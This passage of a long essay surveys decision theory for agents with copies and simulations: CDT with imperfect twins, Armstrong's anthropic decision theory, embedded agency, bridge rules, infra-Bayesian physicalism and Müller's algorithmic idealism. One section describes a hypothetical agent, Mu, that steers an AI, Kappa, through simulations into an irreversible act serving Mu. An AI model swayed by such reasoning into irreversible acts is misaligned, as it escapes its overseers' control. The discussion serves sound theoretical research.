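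To see what happens without exact copies, Cooper and colleagues describe a bank robber called Dorothea and her twin, Theodora. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and decides twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if they both cooperate, 2 if they both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only Theodora does. Each can leave her choice to chance. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability

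1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Two awakenings make six simulations, so Dorothea gives herself one chance in seven of being the real Dorothea. CDT then permits three policies:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected payoff, judged in advance |
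|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| About 36% | 1.68 |
| About 88% | 2.19 |

The policies CDT permits include both the best possible one and the worst, which is to cooperate with probability 36%. The theorems guarantee that CDT permits the best policy, but not that an agent who follows CDT will settle on it.

How much can be proved depends on how the other parties' behaviour varies with yours:

- If a polynomial with no negative coefficients describes the dependence, as it can in this example, a fixed number of simulations reproduces it exactly, and CDT permits the best policy.
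- If the dependence is merely continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, simulations can approximate it as closely as we like. Some series of policies that CDT permits in the approximations then approaches the best policy, or the set of best policies if there are several.
- If the dependence is differentiable, meaning that it also has a definite slope everywhere, we can do without simulations. A rule called generalised generalised thirding gives you a credence in being each thing that depends on you, weighted by how strongly it responds to small changes in your policy. CDT again permits the best policy.

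The last rule handles a version in which Dorothea also takes a drug, which has a 20% chance of making her choose at random. The formula for Theodora's behaviour now contains a square root, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it. One suitable choice of weights gives Dorothea a credence of 1/6 in being herself and 5/6 in being Theodora at one of her awakenings. If she is herself, cooperating costs 2. If she is Theodora, it raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Cooperating is better overall:

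(5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6

Cooperating for certain is also the best policy in advance.

However, if the other party's behaviour can jump suddenly, then in some problems no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT permit the best policy. A theory is "reasonable" here if it gives you some credence in being any exact copy that might exist, treats your choice as raising the chance that this copy does the same, and gives you no credence in being in a situation that cannot arise. The results also require the parties to randomise independently each time they act.

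The 5/6 seems to measure how strongly Theodora's choice depends on Dorothea's. The number is hard to read as a belief about where Dorothea is, because nobody in the story is simulating her and infinitely many other weights would make CDT permit exactly the same policies. Cooper and colleagues note that CDT can miss the best policy if twins in different-coloured shoes refuse to consider that they might be each other. So the method can handle Carlsmith's blue and red hats only if people in blue hats give some credence to being the person in the red one.

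The theorems also don't answer the objection from selfishness. They assign one set of payoffs to the whole story, so when Dorothea thinks she is probably Theodora, she still wants the shortest sentence for Dorothea.

### Choosing without asking which one you are

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes to do without these credences. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether a woman is woken once or twice. If she is woken twice, a drug makes her forget the first awakening before the second. In a variant without the drug, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person after heads, or two identical people in identical rooms after tails. Each person it creates may buy a ticket that pays $1 (£1 in the paper) if the coin landed tails. What is the most they should pay?

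If you find yourself in one of the rooms, you might reason that you were bound to find yourself somewhere, so tails still has a probability of 1/2. You might also reason that there are three equally likely situations, two of which come with tails, so the probability is 2/3. These are halfing and thirding again. But neither figure fixes the price. It also depends on whether you count only your own ticket or the tickets of everyone who will decide as you do:

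| | Tails has probability 1/2 | Tails has probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| You count only your own ticket | $0.50 | $0.67 |
| You count every ticket your choice settles | $0.67 | $0.80 |

Someone who offers 67 cents could therefore hold either opinion. Armstrong points out that a halfer who follows EDT generally acts like a thirder who follows CDT. The usual ways of testing a probability don't help much either. If we repeated the experiment many times, tails would come up half the time, but two thirds of the people would have been created after tails. Betting arguments don't settle which opinion is right, because the right bet depends on how much the copies value one another.

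So Armstrong uses only the probability that someone outside the experiment would give, which is 1/2, and asks what price would be best for everyone to pay. Let the price be *x*. If the copies' gains are to be added up, the expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*

This is positive as long as *x* is below 2/3 of a dollar. If the copies' gains are to be averaged, the second person created after tails adds nothing to the average:

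½ × (1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = ½ − *x*

The highest acceptable price is then half a dollar. The two answers look like the bets of a thirder and a halfer, but they differ because of values, not beliefs.

With averaging, the highest price depends even on who else is in the population. If the copies also care about eight bystanders who buy no tickets, it rises from 50 cents to about 64, and it approaches 67 as the number of bystanders grows. Halfers have a similar problem, because their probabilities can depend on which group of observers they imagine being randomly chosen from.

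An agent that existed before the toss could commit its future copies to the best price. No such agent exists here, so Armstrong adds the principle that the origin of a problem shouldn't affect the decision. These people should therefore pay the same price as people who face the same choices, consequences and probabilities in a problem where such an agent did exist.

Selfish copies need more care, because "selfish" turns out to have two meanings. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that after heads the machine creates one of them at random. If Beauty is physically selfish, she cares only about the person in her own body. If she is psychologically selfish, she also counts Snow White as herself when Snow White is the only one who exists. After tails, she cares only about Beauty in either case. Her gains are:

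| | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Highest acceptable price | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

So someone who identifies with a body should pay more for the same ticket than someone who identifies with a pattern of mind. The calculation gives weight to a world without Beauty, although the Beauty who buys the ticket knows that she exists. The same updateless reasoning favors the left-hand box in Bomb. Armstrong prefers to derive a useful concept of identity from what a person cares about, rather than the reverse. He admits that a causal decision theorist could reject the principle he relies on for selfish copies, which is that they should take into account that they will decide alike.

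People who aren't identical may have no guarantee that they will decide alike. In Armstrong's full theory, anthropic decision theory, they look for what he calls self-confirming linkings. A linking is a restriction on the decisions that two agents can reach together, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. If two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma believe they will choose alike, they both cooperate, which makes the belief correct. If they believe they will choose differently, they both defect, which makes the belief false. An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises its expected utility on that assumption.

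Suppose each person has a 50% chance of liking the ticket's colour, which would make the ticket worth 5 cents more to them. Outside a narrow range of prices just above 67 cents, they can still correctly expect to make the same decision. But agents with different interests may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperation. Armstrong leaves that to some agreed method of division and says that his theory is incomplete without one.

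### Is everything that depends on your choice something you might be?

In a LessWrong discussion where Armstrong's paper came up, Chris Leong wanted to separate the question of which things depend on your decision from the question of which things you might turn out to be. A perfect predictor might forecast your choice from a few general facts about you, without creating anything conscious. Abram Demski was drawn to treating these as a single question, though he was far from certain. On his view, anything that depends on you contains you somewhere in its computation, and someone who predicts you by reasoning about you runs an instance of you just as much as someone who simulates your neurons.

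Leong pointed out that a predictor needs only one simulation to forecast any number of identical people. If a million real people face the boxes, you would have only about a one in a million chance of being the simulation. Demski replied that this doesn't matter. If you are the simulation, your choice fills a million boxes, each with $1,000,000. Multiplied by one in a million, this comes to about $1,000,000, compared with the $1,000 that you would probably give up by taking one box. Jessica Taylor had proved a theorem in 2016 from which Demski concluded that such sums always balance. (They do so here only if everyone, simulated or real, cares about all the players' money.)

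Demski mainly argued that the two questions may not differ. One robot might assign a probability to being each of several instances, while another assigns a degree of concern to each. If both multiply the same numbers by the same payoffs, they run equivalent code, and only the programmer's comments differ. Demski also thought it simpler to use the connections that decision theory needs anyway than to add a separate list of conscious beings.

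Leong answered that a theory could accept such a list as an input. People who disagreed about consciousness could then use the same decision theory, and anyone who agreed with Demski could list everything that depends on them. Leong thought simplicity was no reason to accept a view that seemed wrong on other grounds. Demski doubted that decision theory and consciousness would separate so neatly. He compared the task to writing software before knowing what it has to do, and at that stage he would rather not commit to calling another program for "consciousness".

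Leong then described two boxes, one that always outputs "true" and one that always outputs "false". A reliable predictor points to one of them and tells you that the box's output will match your choice. The output now seems to depend on you, but nobody would think they might be the box. The same box could also match the choices of two people in completely different situations.

Demski replied that the box has him in its history, in the way that a transcript contains the speakers' reasoning without being conscious. The predictor presumably worked out his choice first and then picked the matching box, so the instance he might be is in the predictor's reasoning, not in the box. This claim is more modest and more plausible than his original one, but it means that something can be linked to you without being something you might be.

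Leong's next case was harder. A trustworthy checker confirms that the predictor is accurate, so you never see how it works. The predictor says that the direction you are about to turn your head corresponds perfectly to the orbit of a certain asteroid. Demski admitted that he found this somewhat difficult. He suspected that the predictor had chosen the asteroid, or the formula connecting it to your head, after predicting you, and would have chosen differently if you had been going to turn the other way. But you already know the asteroid and the formula, so when you imagine turning left instead of right, only the asteroid's orbit is left to vary, and that surely doesn't depend on you. Demski ended by asking what "varies with" should mean in his own view, and he didn't have an answer.

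### Where am I, or what does my output do?

The question "Where am I?" makes sense to someone who thinks of themselves as a physical thing, even if the evidence can't answer it. Dr. Evil has one body, in one base, and wants to know whether that base is the one on the moon. Someone who thinks of themselves as a computation denies having a single location. The computation outputs "surrender" in both bases or in neither, so it only has to work out what each output would do in both bases together. Cooper and colleagues draw a similar contrast between two ways of reaching one-boxing. In the simulation argument, you influence either the prediction or the real choice, without knowing which, whereas in theories such as FDT you influence both at once.

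The two ways of thinking can lead to the same decision. If the computation surrenders, the original loses *V* and the duplicate avoids *T*. A computation that gives both instances equal weight therefore surrenders if *T* is greater than *V*, as Elga's Dr. Evil does when he has 50% credence that he is the duplicate. The 50% is a belief for Dr. Evil, whereas the equal weights are part of the computation's values, as with Demski's two robots.

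But the values don't have to be equal. The night before, Dr. Evil cares about his plan and not about any duplicates, so he would want himself to ignore such a message. A computation that still served that goal would refuse to surrender in both bases. The Force would then torture the duplicate, who remembers being Dr. Evil and wanted to avoid torture just as much. Someone who asks only what their output does everywhere still has to decide whose losses to count. An indexically selfish person who asks "Where am I?" avoids this decision because they count only their own losses.

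The two questions can also seem to give different advice about Newcomb's boxes. Give a selfish simulation and a selfish real person equal weight, and ask what each output leads to in both places:

- Take one box: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- Take both: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500

Carlsmith's figures for the same situation were $5,000 and $5,500. They differ from $500,000 and $500 because CDT holds the other instance's choice fixed, not because of anything about identity. A person who follows EDT or FDT would also calculate $500,000 and $500 if they were sure of being one physical thing and 50% confident of being the real one.

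Suppose the replica of Dr. Evil's base has a scratch on one wall, and both villains know that the original base does not. Each can tell which one he is by looking at the wall, so a selfish Dr. Evil will surrender only if he sees the scratch. A computation that weighs both instances equally reaches the same result by choosing the policy of surrendering if there is a scratch and holding out otherwise. The duplicate escapes the torture and the original keeps his plan. Without the scratch, no policy could assign them different actions.

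## Can a theory start from the physical world and find the agent in it?

Dr. Evil received a message telling him that there were two bases with the same mind in both. Agents don't normally get such messages. At best, an agent has a model of the physical world and has to work out which parts of the model are its own body, its copies and the consequences of its choice. A good enough physical theory should include the agent if it is a physical thing, or at least imply where it runs if it is a computation. Either result is hard to get from physics alone.

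### A player inside the game

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can model the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is a fact about that world, and since she takes only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others.

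The standard model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, an idealised learner devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. It gives a program of length *n* bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so ten extra bits reduce a program's weight by a factor of about a thousand. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could run, but no computer could run AIXI, so it can never appear in its own model of the world.

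Emmy has no controller that defines her output. Suppose she is a warehouse robot with a perfect list of the positions of all the atoms in the warehouse, none of which is labelled "Emmy's output". Her output might be the movement of her gripper, the current in the motor that moves it, or the result of the program that sets the current. If a second robot runs the same program and has had the same experiences, she might control both grippers or only her own, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself. Physics doesn't specify where that boundary is or which effects she controls as a result.

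Nesov's agents deal with this by proving what depends on their decision, but they start with a complete definition of the world. Emmy can't have one, because her memory is only a small part of the warehouse. For the same reason, she can't learn in the usual way, by starting with many complete descriptions of the world and discarding those that conflict with what she sees.

One might try to make AIXI less like Alexei by having it predict its own actions along with its observations, as if both came from one source. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) focus on such a variant in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They try to define exactly the failures commonly attributed to AIXI as a model of embedded agents, and to prove that these failures occur.

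### Rules for finding the camera

Another possible repair is to keep ordinary physics and add "bridge rules" that specify which physical events count as the agent's observations and actions. For a robot, one rule might translate the state of a patch of matter into the pixels of its camera. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel argue against this way of putting an agent into a world in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*.

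Their first complaint is about program length. AIXI favours short programs because we expect the laws of nature to be simple, but a program that produces one camera's pictures also needs a bridge rule, which is probably longer than the laws. A rule that picks out a clump of dust in space is about as long as one that picks out a robot, so before such an agent has seen much, it finds it about as plausible that it is the dust as that it is the robot.

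The second complaint is that bridge rules give the observer a special place in the world. "All the pixels go black" is a very short description of an event from the camera's point of view. An agent can therefore briefly describe a hypothesis in which physics works normally until all the pixels go black and differently afterwards. If the exception takes ten more bits to describe, the hypothesis keeps about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics. But to a physicist, a black picture might only mean that a towel is covering the camera, which is no reason to expect the laws of nature to change.

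An agent of this sort also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't treat the fact that evolution explains its existence as evidence for evolution.

Kosoy and Appel add a stranger risk. Mu, an agent in a purely hypothetical universe, simulates the surroundings of Kappa, an AI in ours. Mu arranges the simulations so that the bridge rule for "I am in Mu's simulation" is shorter than the rule for "I am in the real world", which makes Kappa almost certain that it is simulated. Mu then makes the simulation diverge from our world at a moment when this will lead Kappa to do something irreversible that suits Mu. The earlier debate about threats between separate worlds left it unclear why anyone should attend to one demand rather than its opposite. Kappa's preference for short bridge rules would give it a reason, although Kappa would also have to predict in some detail what Mu wants.

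### The robot that read its own code

Suppose an agent has nevertheless found itself in its model. In an online essay, Jessica Taylor describes a robot that studies physics and discovers that its source code is A. It then chooses action X over action Y. Later it runs A on a computer with the same observations as input and sees it output X. When it chose X, the robot felt that it could have done Y instead. If it was right, there is a possible world with the same laws of physics in which it does Y. But in that world A would have to output Y for the same observations, which is as impossible as 6288 and 1048 having a different sum.

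Taylor considers two ways to avoid such impossible worlds. The first denies that there is a fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. Before the robot decides, it doesn't know which action it will take, so it can work out what follows from each and choose accordingly, as Slepnev's proof-searching agents do. Once it knows that A outputs X, every statement that begins "if I do Y" is vacuously true.

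On this view, the open options depend on who is asking and how much they have worked out. Taylor sees this as the main difficulty, because it leaves one agent with no good way to judge another's decision. For example, an engineer who has already run A knows that the robot will do X. For the engineer, any claim about what Y would lead to is empty, including the claim that Y would have been better.

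Demski had moved somewhat away from the view that there are no such facts, and he also thought that "if… then" statements of this logical kind were the wrong way to spell it out. One of his reasons is called the happy dance problem. Suppose you think you have a 50% chance of finding money and, if you find it, a 10% chance of dancing. You evaluate the policy "if I find money, I dance" by supposing that this statement is true. It is true when you find nothing (50% of cases) and when you find money and dance (5%). The chance of money given the policy is therefore 5/55, or about 9%. For "if I find money, I don't dance", it is 45/95, or about 47%. Dancing thus seems to make finding money less likely, even though you would dance only after finding it.

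Taylor replied that the robot should choose after it has seen the money, because the problem then disappears. Demski accepted this, but the reply doesn't help an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance, as UDT requires. He thought that defenders of the no-facts view should treat the probability of each outcome given each action as basic, instead of calculating it by dividing one probability by another. An agent could then assign probabilities to the outcomes of an action even when it is certain that it won't take that action. He claimed that this would protect the agent from the 5-and-10 problem.

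### A different choice, a different program

Taylor's second answer, which she had come to prefer, is that if the robot had done Y, its source code would not have been A. The same code can't produce two different policies, so a robot that would do Y in this situation has different code, B. When it looks up its own code, it sees B. The mistake in the original question was to suppose that a robot could read "A" and then do Y.

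Here, the code that the robot reads in the morning depends on its whole policy, including what it would do in the afternoon, whereas we normally assume that what you see today depends only on what you did before today. For the robot to have code B, its programmers would have had to write B, so something about them would have been different too. According to Taylor, this chain of differences has to end somewhere, perhaps in the initial conditions of the universe or in a random event. Accepting this means that she never has to reason about a contradiction. A proof that code A takes the $5 no longer interferes with the robot's reasoning about taking the $10, because the robot would have had different code if it had taken the $10. It therefore doesn't need Nesov's rule that it must take any action it has ruled out.

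One reader asked which code B is, since countless programs do Y. Taylor conceded that her account doesn't specify one, but said the choice makes no difference in most decision problems. Another reader proposed a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one way to choose B, by changing the code as little as possible.

Demski objected that the worlds in which the robot has other code may be a bad guide to this one. His example is a robot that repeatedly chooses between left, which has always paid $10, and right, which pays $5. To consider going right, the robot has to imagine a version of itself whose code goes right despite that experience. Such code might mostly occur in peculiar worlds where the situation rarely comes up and going right pays $100.

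He then made the example worse by supposing that some of these imaginary robots have a built-in exception that makes them go right on a tenth of their turns, and that one of them lives in a world with enormous rewards. The real robot would like to be that one, so whenever its share of right turns falls below a tenth, it goes right again. It averages 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $5 = $9.50 a turn instead of $10, and no amount of experience corrects the mistake. Demski admitted he was guessing about how such a robot would reason.

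Taylor answered that the alternative, keeping the robot's code fixed, was even stranger. If a robot built to maximise its payment goes right, we could suppose that going right pays more, that the robot is maximising something else, or that it isn't a maximiser. Someone who keeps the code fixed has to suppose the first, even though left obviously pays more. Taylor also saw that her account resembles EDT, because it treats a choice as evidence about what sort of agent one is. Demski's worry is therefore a familiar one, since a robot that goes right in order to be the lucky robot is reasoning much like Nozick's baseball player.

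The second answer is also hard to combine with the claim that you are a computation. A's computation leads to X. If you are that computation, a world in which the robot has code B contains a different agent in your body, and "if I had done Y" can't describe that world. The phrase makes sense if "I" refers to the robot as a physical object, which its makers could have programmed differently. The first answer doesn't have this problem, because it only needs an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do.

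### Which computations does the world run?

Kosoy and Appel want to do without bridge rules. In their theory, a hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the results of programs, because an agent with limited computing power is uncertain about those results too. The hypothesis specifies which combinations of the two are possible. The agent then applies the "bridge transform" to find out which facts about computations the physical world contains. Roughly, the agent learns which programs the world runs and can look for its own program among them.

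Suppose, for example, that the program that decides the mathematician's breakfast returns either "eggs" or "toast". The agent doesn't know which and has no probabilities for them, which is called Knightian uncertainty. One possible world contains a printer connected to a machine that runs the program, and another contains only a stone.

| Result of the program | World with the printer | World with the stone |
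|---|---|---|
| Eggs | The tape reads "eggs" | The stone lies there |
| Toast | The tape reads "toast" | The stone lies there |

For each physical state, the transform identifies the results compatible with it. A tape that reads "eggs" is compatible with only one result, so in that world the result is physically present and the program counts as running. The stone is compatible with both results, so nothing requires the program to be running there. This closely resembles Taylor's suggested test for whether a physical system embeds a computation, and it has the same side effect. The contents of Newcomb's opaque box reveal the result of your deliberation, so your deliberation counts as running even if the predictor found the result by a short proof. Kosoy and Appel can accept this because they speak of facts about computations, and a world may contain one fact about a program without going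 through all its steps.

The example works only because the agent is uncertain about the result. If it were sure that the program leads to eggs, the stone would also be compatible only with that result, and the program would count as running in the stone. Likewise, according to a reply to a reader, the universe always counts as running 2 + 2. This is why the theory needs infra-Bayesianism, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of distributions and judges each policy by the worst one in the set.

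Kosoy and Appel also define an agent's preferences in terms of computations. Preferences can't be about physical states, because the agent may later learn that the world consists of quantum fields and not of the objects it used to care about. An agent that wants diamonds cares about simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. A selfish agent cares about its own program, especially which experiences that program receives as input.

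To evaluate a policy, the agent considers only the possibilities in which its program follows that policy, and finds the worst expected loss among them. If its program runs in two rooms, the policy covers both, because a program has only one result for a given input. The exception is a copy with false memories. If someone starts a copy that remembers ten years of work no instance ever did, the agent takes no responsibility for what that copy does, because it couldn't learn anything if it had to allow for every memory someone might invent. But if those ten years of work happened anywhere in the world, the memories count as real. So if a predictor simulates the agent with its actual memories, the agent does have to consider what the simulation chooses.

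### Worse than nothing

The theory imposes an odd restriction on preferences. Kosoy explained it to a reader with an agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The world may run the agent's program on neither, on one of them, or on both. The restriction, called monotonicity, says that running more can never make things worse. Here are two sets of losses, where a higher number is worse:

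| What the agent experiences | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Only the red room | 7 | 10 |
| Only the green room | 4 | −5 |
| Both rooms | 2 | 5 |

The last column could describe someone who is tortured in the red room and would rather not exist than be there. An agent of Kosoy and Appel's kind can't have that preference. If it is selfish, no outcome can be worse for it than death. More generally, the destruction of the universe has to be the worst possible outcome for it, and an additional world with no connection to ours can never be bad on balance, whatever happens in it.

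The stone example shows where this restriction comes from. Under the transform, nothing requires the stone to run the program, but the possibility that it does is never ruled out. Since the agent prepares for the worst, it would assume that every stone was already running any computation it hated, and nothing it did could change that assumption. It would therefore behave as if it had some other loss function that obeys the restriction. If the agent likes a computation, it assumes that the world runs that computation only where it must, so it has a reason to build a machine that runs it.

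A reader asked how this could describe humans, who easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy answered that she didn't know. About a year later, she called it the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. The theory was still her best guess. Another reader suggested that the flaw is in humans, because evolution made us avoid certain kinds of suffering so single-mindedly that we can prefer not existing. That might explain the preference, but it doesn't show that someone facing torture is wrong to have it.

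A later, non-monotonic version of the theory lifts the restriction. This changes what the agent does only if the agent can conclude that a world does not run some program. It isn't enough for the agent not to be forced to conclude that the world does run it.

### Starting from the state of the observer

The physicist Markus Müller starts from the agent's present state and aims to derive the physical world from it. *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) opens with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan him and simulate him on a computer. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor laughs and says that this isn't a question, because the patient already knows all about the human being in the bed now and the computer that will run a program later.

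Müller thinks that the patient deserves an answer. Nobody else could check it, because the simulated patient will report having woken up whatever the truth is. But the patient is about to undergo an experiment, and Müller finds it absurd that nothing can be said about what he should expect. (Soares would side with the doctor, since he denies that any fact is left over once we know what each body is doing.)

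The theory has two postulates. The first is that at any moment you are a "self state", an abstract pattern that contains everything relevant about you, including your memories. You have no location beyond that. The second is that your present self state alone fixes the objective chance of each self state you could be in next. These are the chances that a universal method of induction, a general way of predicting the future from patterns in past data, would assign if it knew your present state completely.

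In Müller's simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a string of zeros and ones that grows one digit at a time. The chance of each new digit is the chance that a universal computer fed random coin tosses would print it next, given that it has already printed the string so far. This favours continuations that a short program can produce. After *n* ones in a row, the chance of a zero is usually around 1/*n*.

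Müller derives three main results. If some physical process that a computer could simulate is in fact producing your experiences, then in the long run the theory predicts the same chances as physics. He also shows that you can expect to find something like a physical world even though the theory doesn't assume one. Take any computable process, and let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The probability that your future comes to follow that process is at least

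2⁻ᴷ

The guaranteed minimum for a world with a 100-bit program is therefore about a thousand times that for a world with a 110-bit program. If your future follows such a process, you can treat yourself as part of a larger world that started in a simple state and has simple laws. The third result is that other people usually share this world with you. If your friend Bob's state contains enough information about his surroundings, what you see happen to Bob will match what Bob should expect to experience.

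Simple laws are less surprising here than Müller suggests, because the second postulate already favours simple continuations. He also assumes that a finite amount of information can describe a person. Strings in the bit model never lose a digit, so an observer cannot forget anything. Müller calls this the erasure problem and is working on a version without it. The revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), an article about the theory, says that an earlier edition claimed too much and recommends treating the approach as an active research programme.

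### Copies and a pink rabbit

According to Müller, you are the pattern that all your exact copies share, rather than any one of them, and what you should expect next doesn't depend on how many there are. His main example comes from cosmology. In a large enough universe, matter will occasionally come together by chance to form a brain just like yours, with false memories of a life on Earth. Such Boltzmann brains might vastly outnumber ordinary ones. If they do, someone who follows Elga's principle and gives equal credence to being each of these brains should expect to see something bizarre at any moment. On Müller's theory, you should expect another ordinary day, because that is how the regularities in your memory continue.

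Müller objects that counting copies adds a principle that physics doesn't contain, and that counting may not give an answer. Suppose a machine makes infinitely many copies of you, each slightly different from the one before. There is no clear point to stop counting, and you can't give them all the same credence. If Müller is right, Dr. Evil and the Philosophy Defense Force would have no reason to start a brain race, since the number of brains in vats wouldn't in itself change what Dr. Evil should expect.

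Anyone who holds this view must accept a strange consequence, which a story about a computer simulation illustrates. You have been watching Charlie, an inhabitant of a simple simulated world, for some time. You then put a giant pink rabbit wearing a spacesuit beside her house, and the figure on your screen is astonished. But what Charlie should expect depends only on her state before the rabbit appeared, and nothing in that state made a rabbit likely. According to Müller, Charlie most likely goes on living in a world without rabbits. The figure on the screen now represents somebody else, whom he calls a changeling. The changeling remembers Charlie's life and is conscious if Charlie was.

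Müller likewise holds that switching off a simulation does not in general end the lives of the people in it, because the computer never created them and only let you share a world with them. We saw earlier that someone who identifies with an abstract computation seems to have no reason to leave a burning building. Müller comes close to accepting this, and even calls death a private experiment that each of us will perform. But it matters a great deal to Kosoy and Appel's selfish agent whether anything in the physical world runs its program, and nothing can be worse for it than for every run to end.

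### What each theory lets you decide

The theories differ in what they take for granted and in what they then have to add:

| | Starts from | Has to add | Result for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics with bridge rules | The physical world | A rule that locates the agent's observations and actions | A best action for one body, if the rule is right |
| Taylor's second answer | A physical world and a choice of policy | A way to pick the code the agent would otherwise have had | A comparison of policies, once there is such a way |
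| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Physical states together with the results of programs | A translation of the agent's values into computations | A ranking of policies |
| Algorithmic idealism | The observer's present state | A way to represent actions | Expectations, but no choices |

Müller acknowledges that his observers make no choices and only move from one state to the next. He points out that the equations of physics don't mention free choice either, and that we can still speak of someone setting up an experiment. That is fair, but it doesn't help the patient decide whether to sign the company's contract. He needs to know what he would experience if he signed and what he would experience if he didn't. Müller's probabilities start from the patient's actual state and already cover whether he signs. The patient might compare the state of having signed with the state of having refused, but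 that would amount to EDT, and he would again have to decide whether signing affects his prospects or is only evidence about them.

Kosoy and Appel's theory comes closest to being usable for making decisions, because it scores every policy, at least when the world and the list of programs are finite. But in 2021 they had not proved that an agent learning by this method will do well, and they called their rule about false memories tentative.

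The theory also builds in an answer to the question of identity. A selfish agent in this theory cares about what its program experiences, and its preferences can't refer to where the program runs. The instance that can pay $400 to save another instance from losing $1,000 therefore counts both losses as its own. If it adds them up, it pays. Kosoy and Appel's examples of loss functions take the smallest loss instead of the sum. An agent that did this here would be indifferent, because one of the two instances loses nothing whether or not the agent pays. Neither agent can refuse on the grounds that the $1,000 belongs to somebody else. To represent a person who does refuse on those grounds, the theory would have to let preferences refer to one particular body, and it would then need the kind of bridge rule it was meant to replace.
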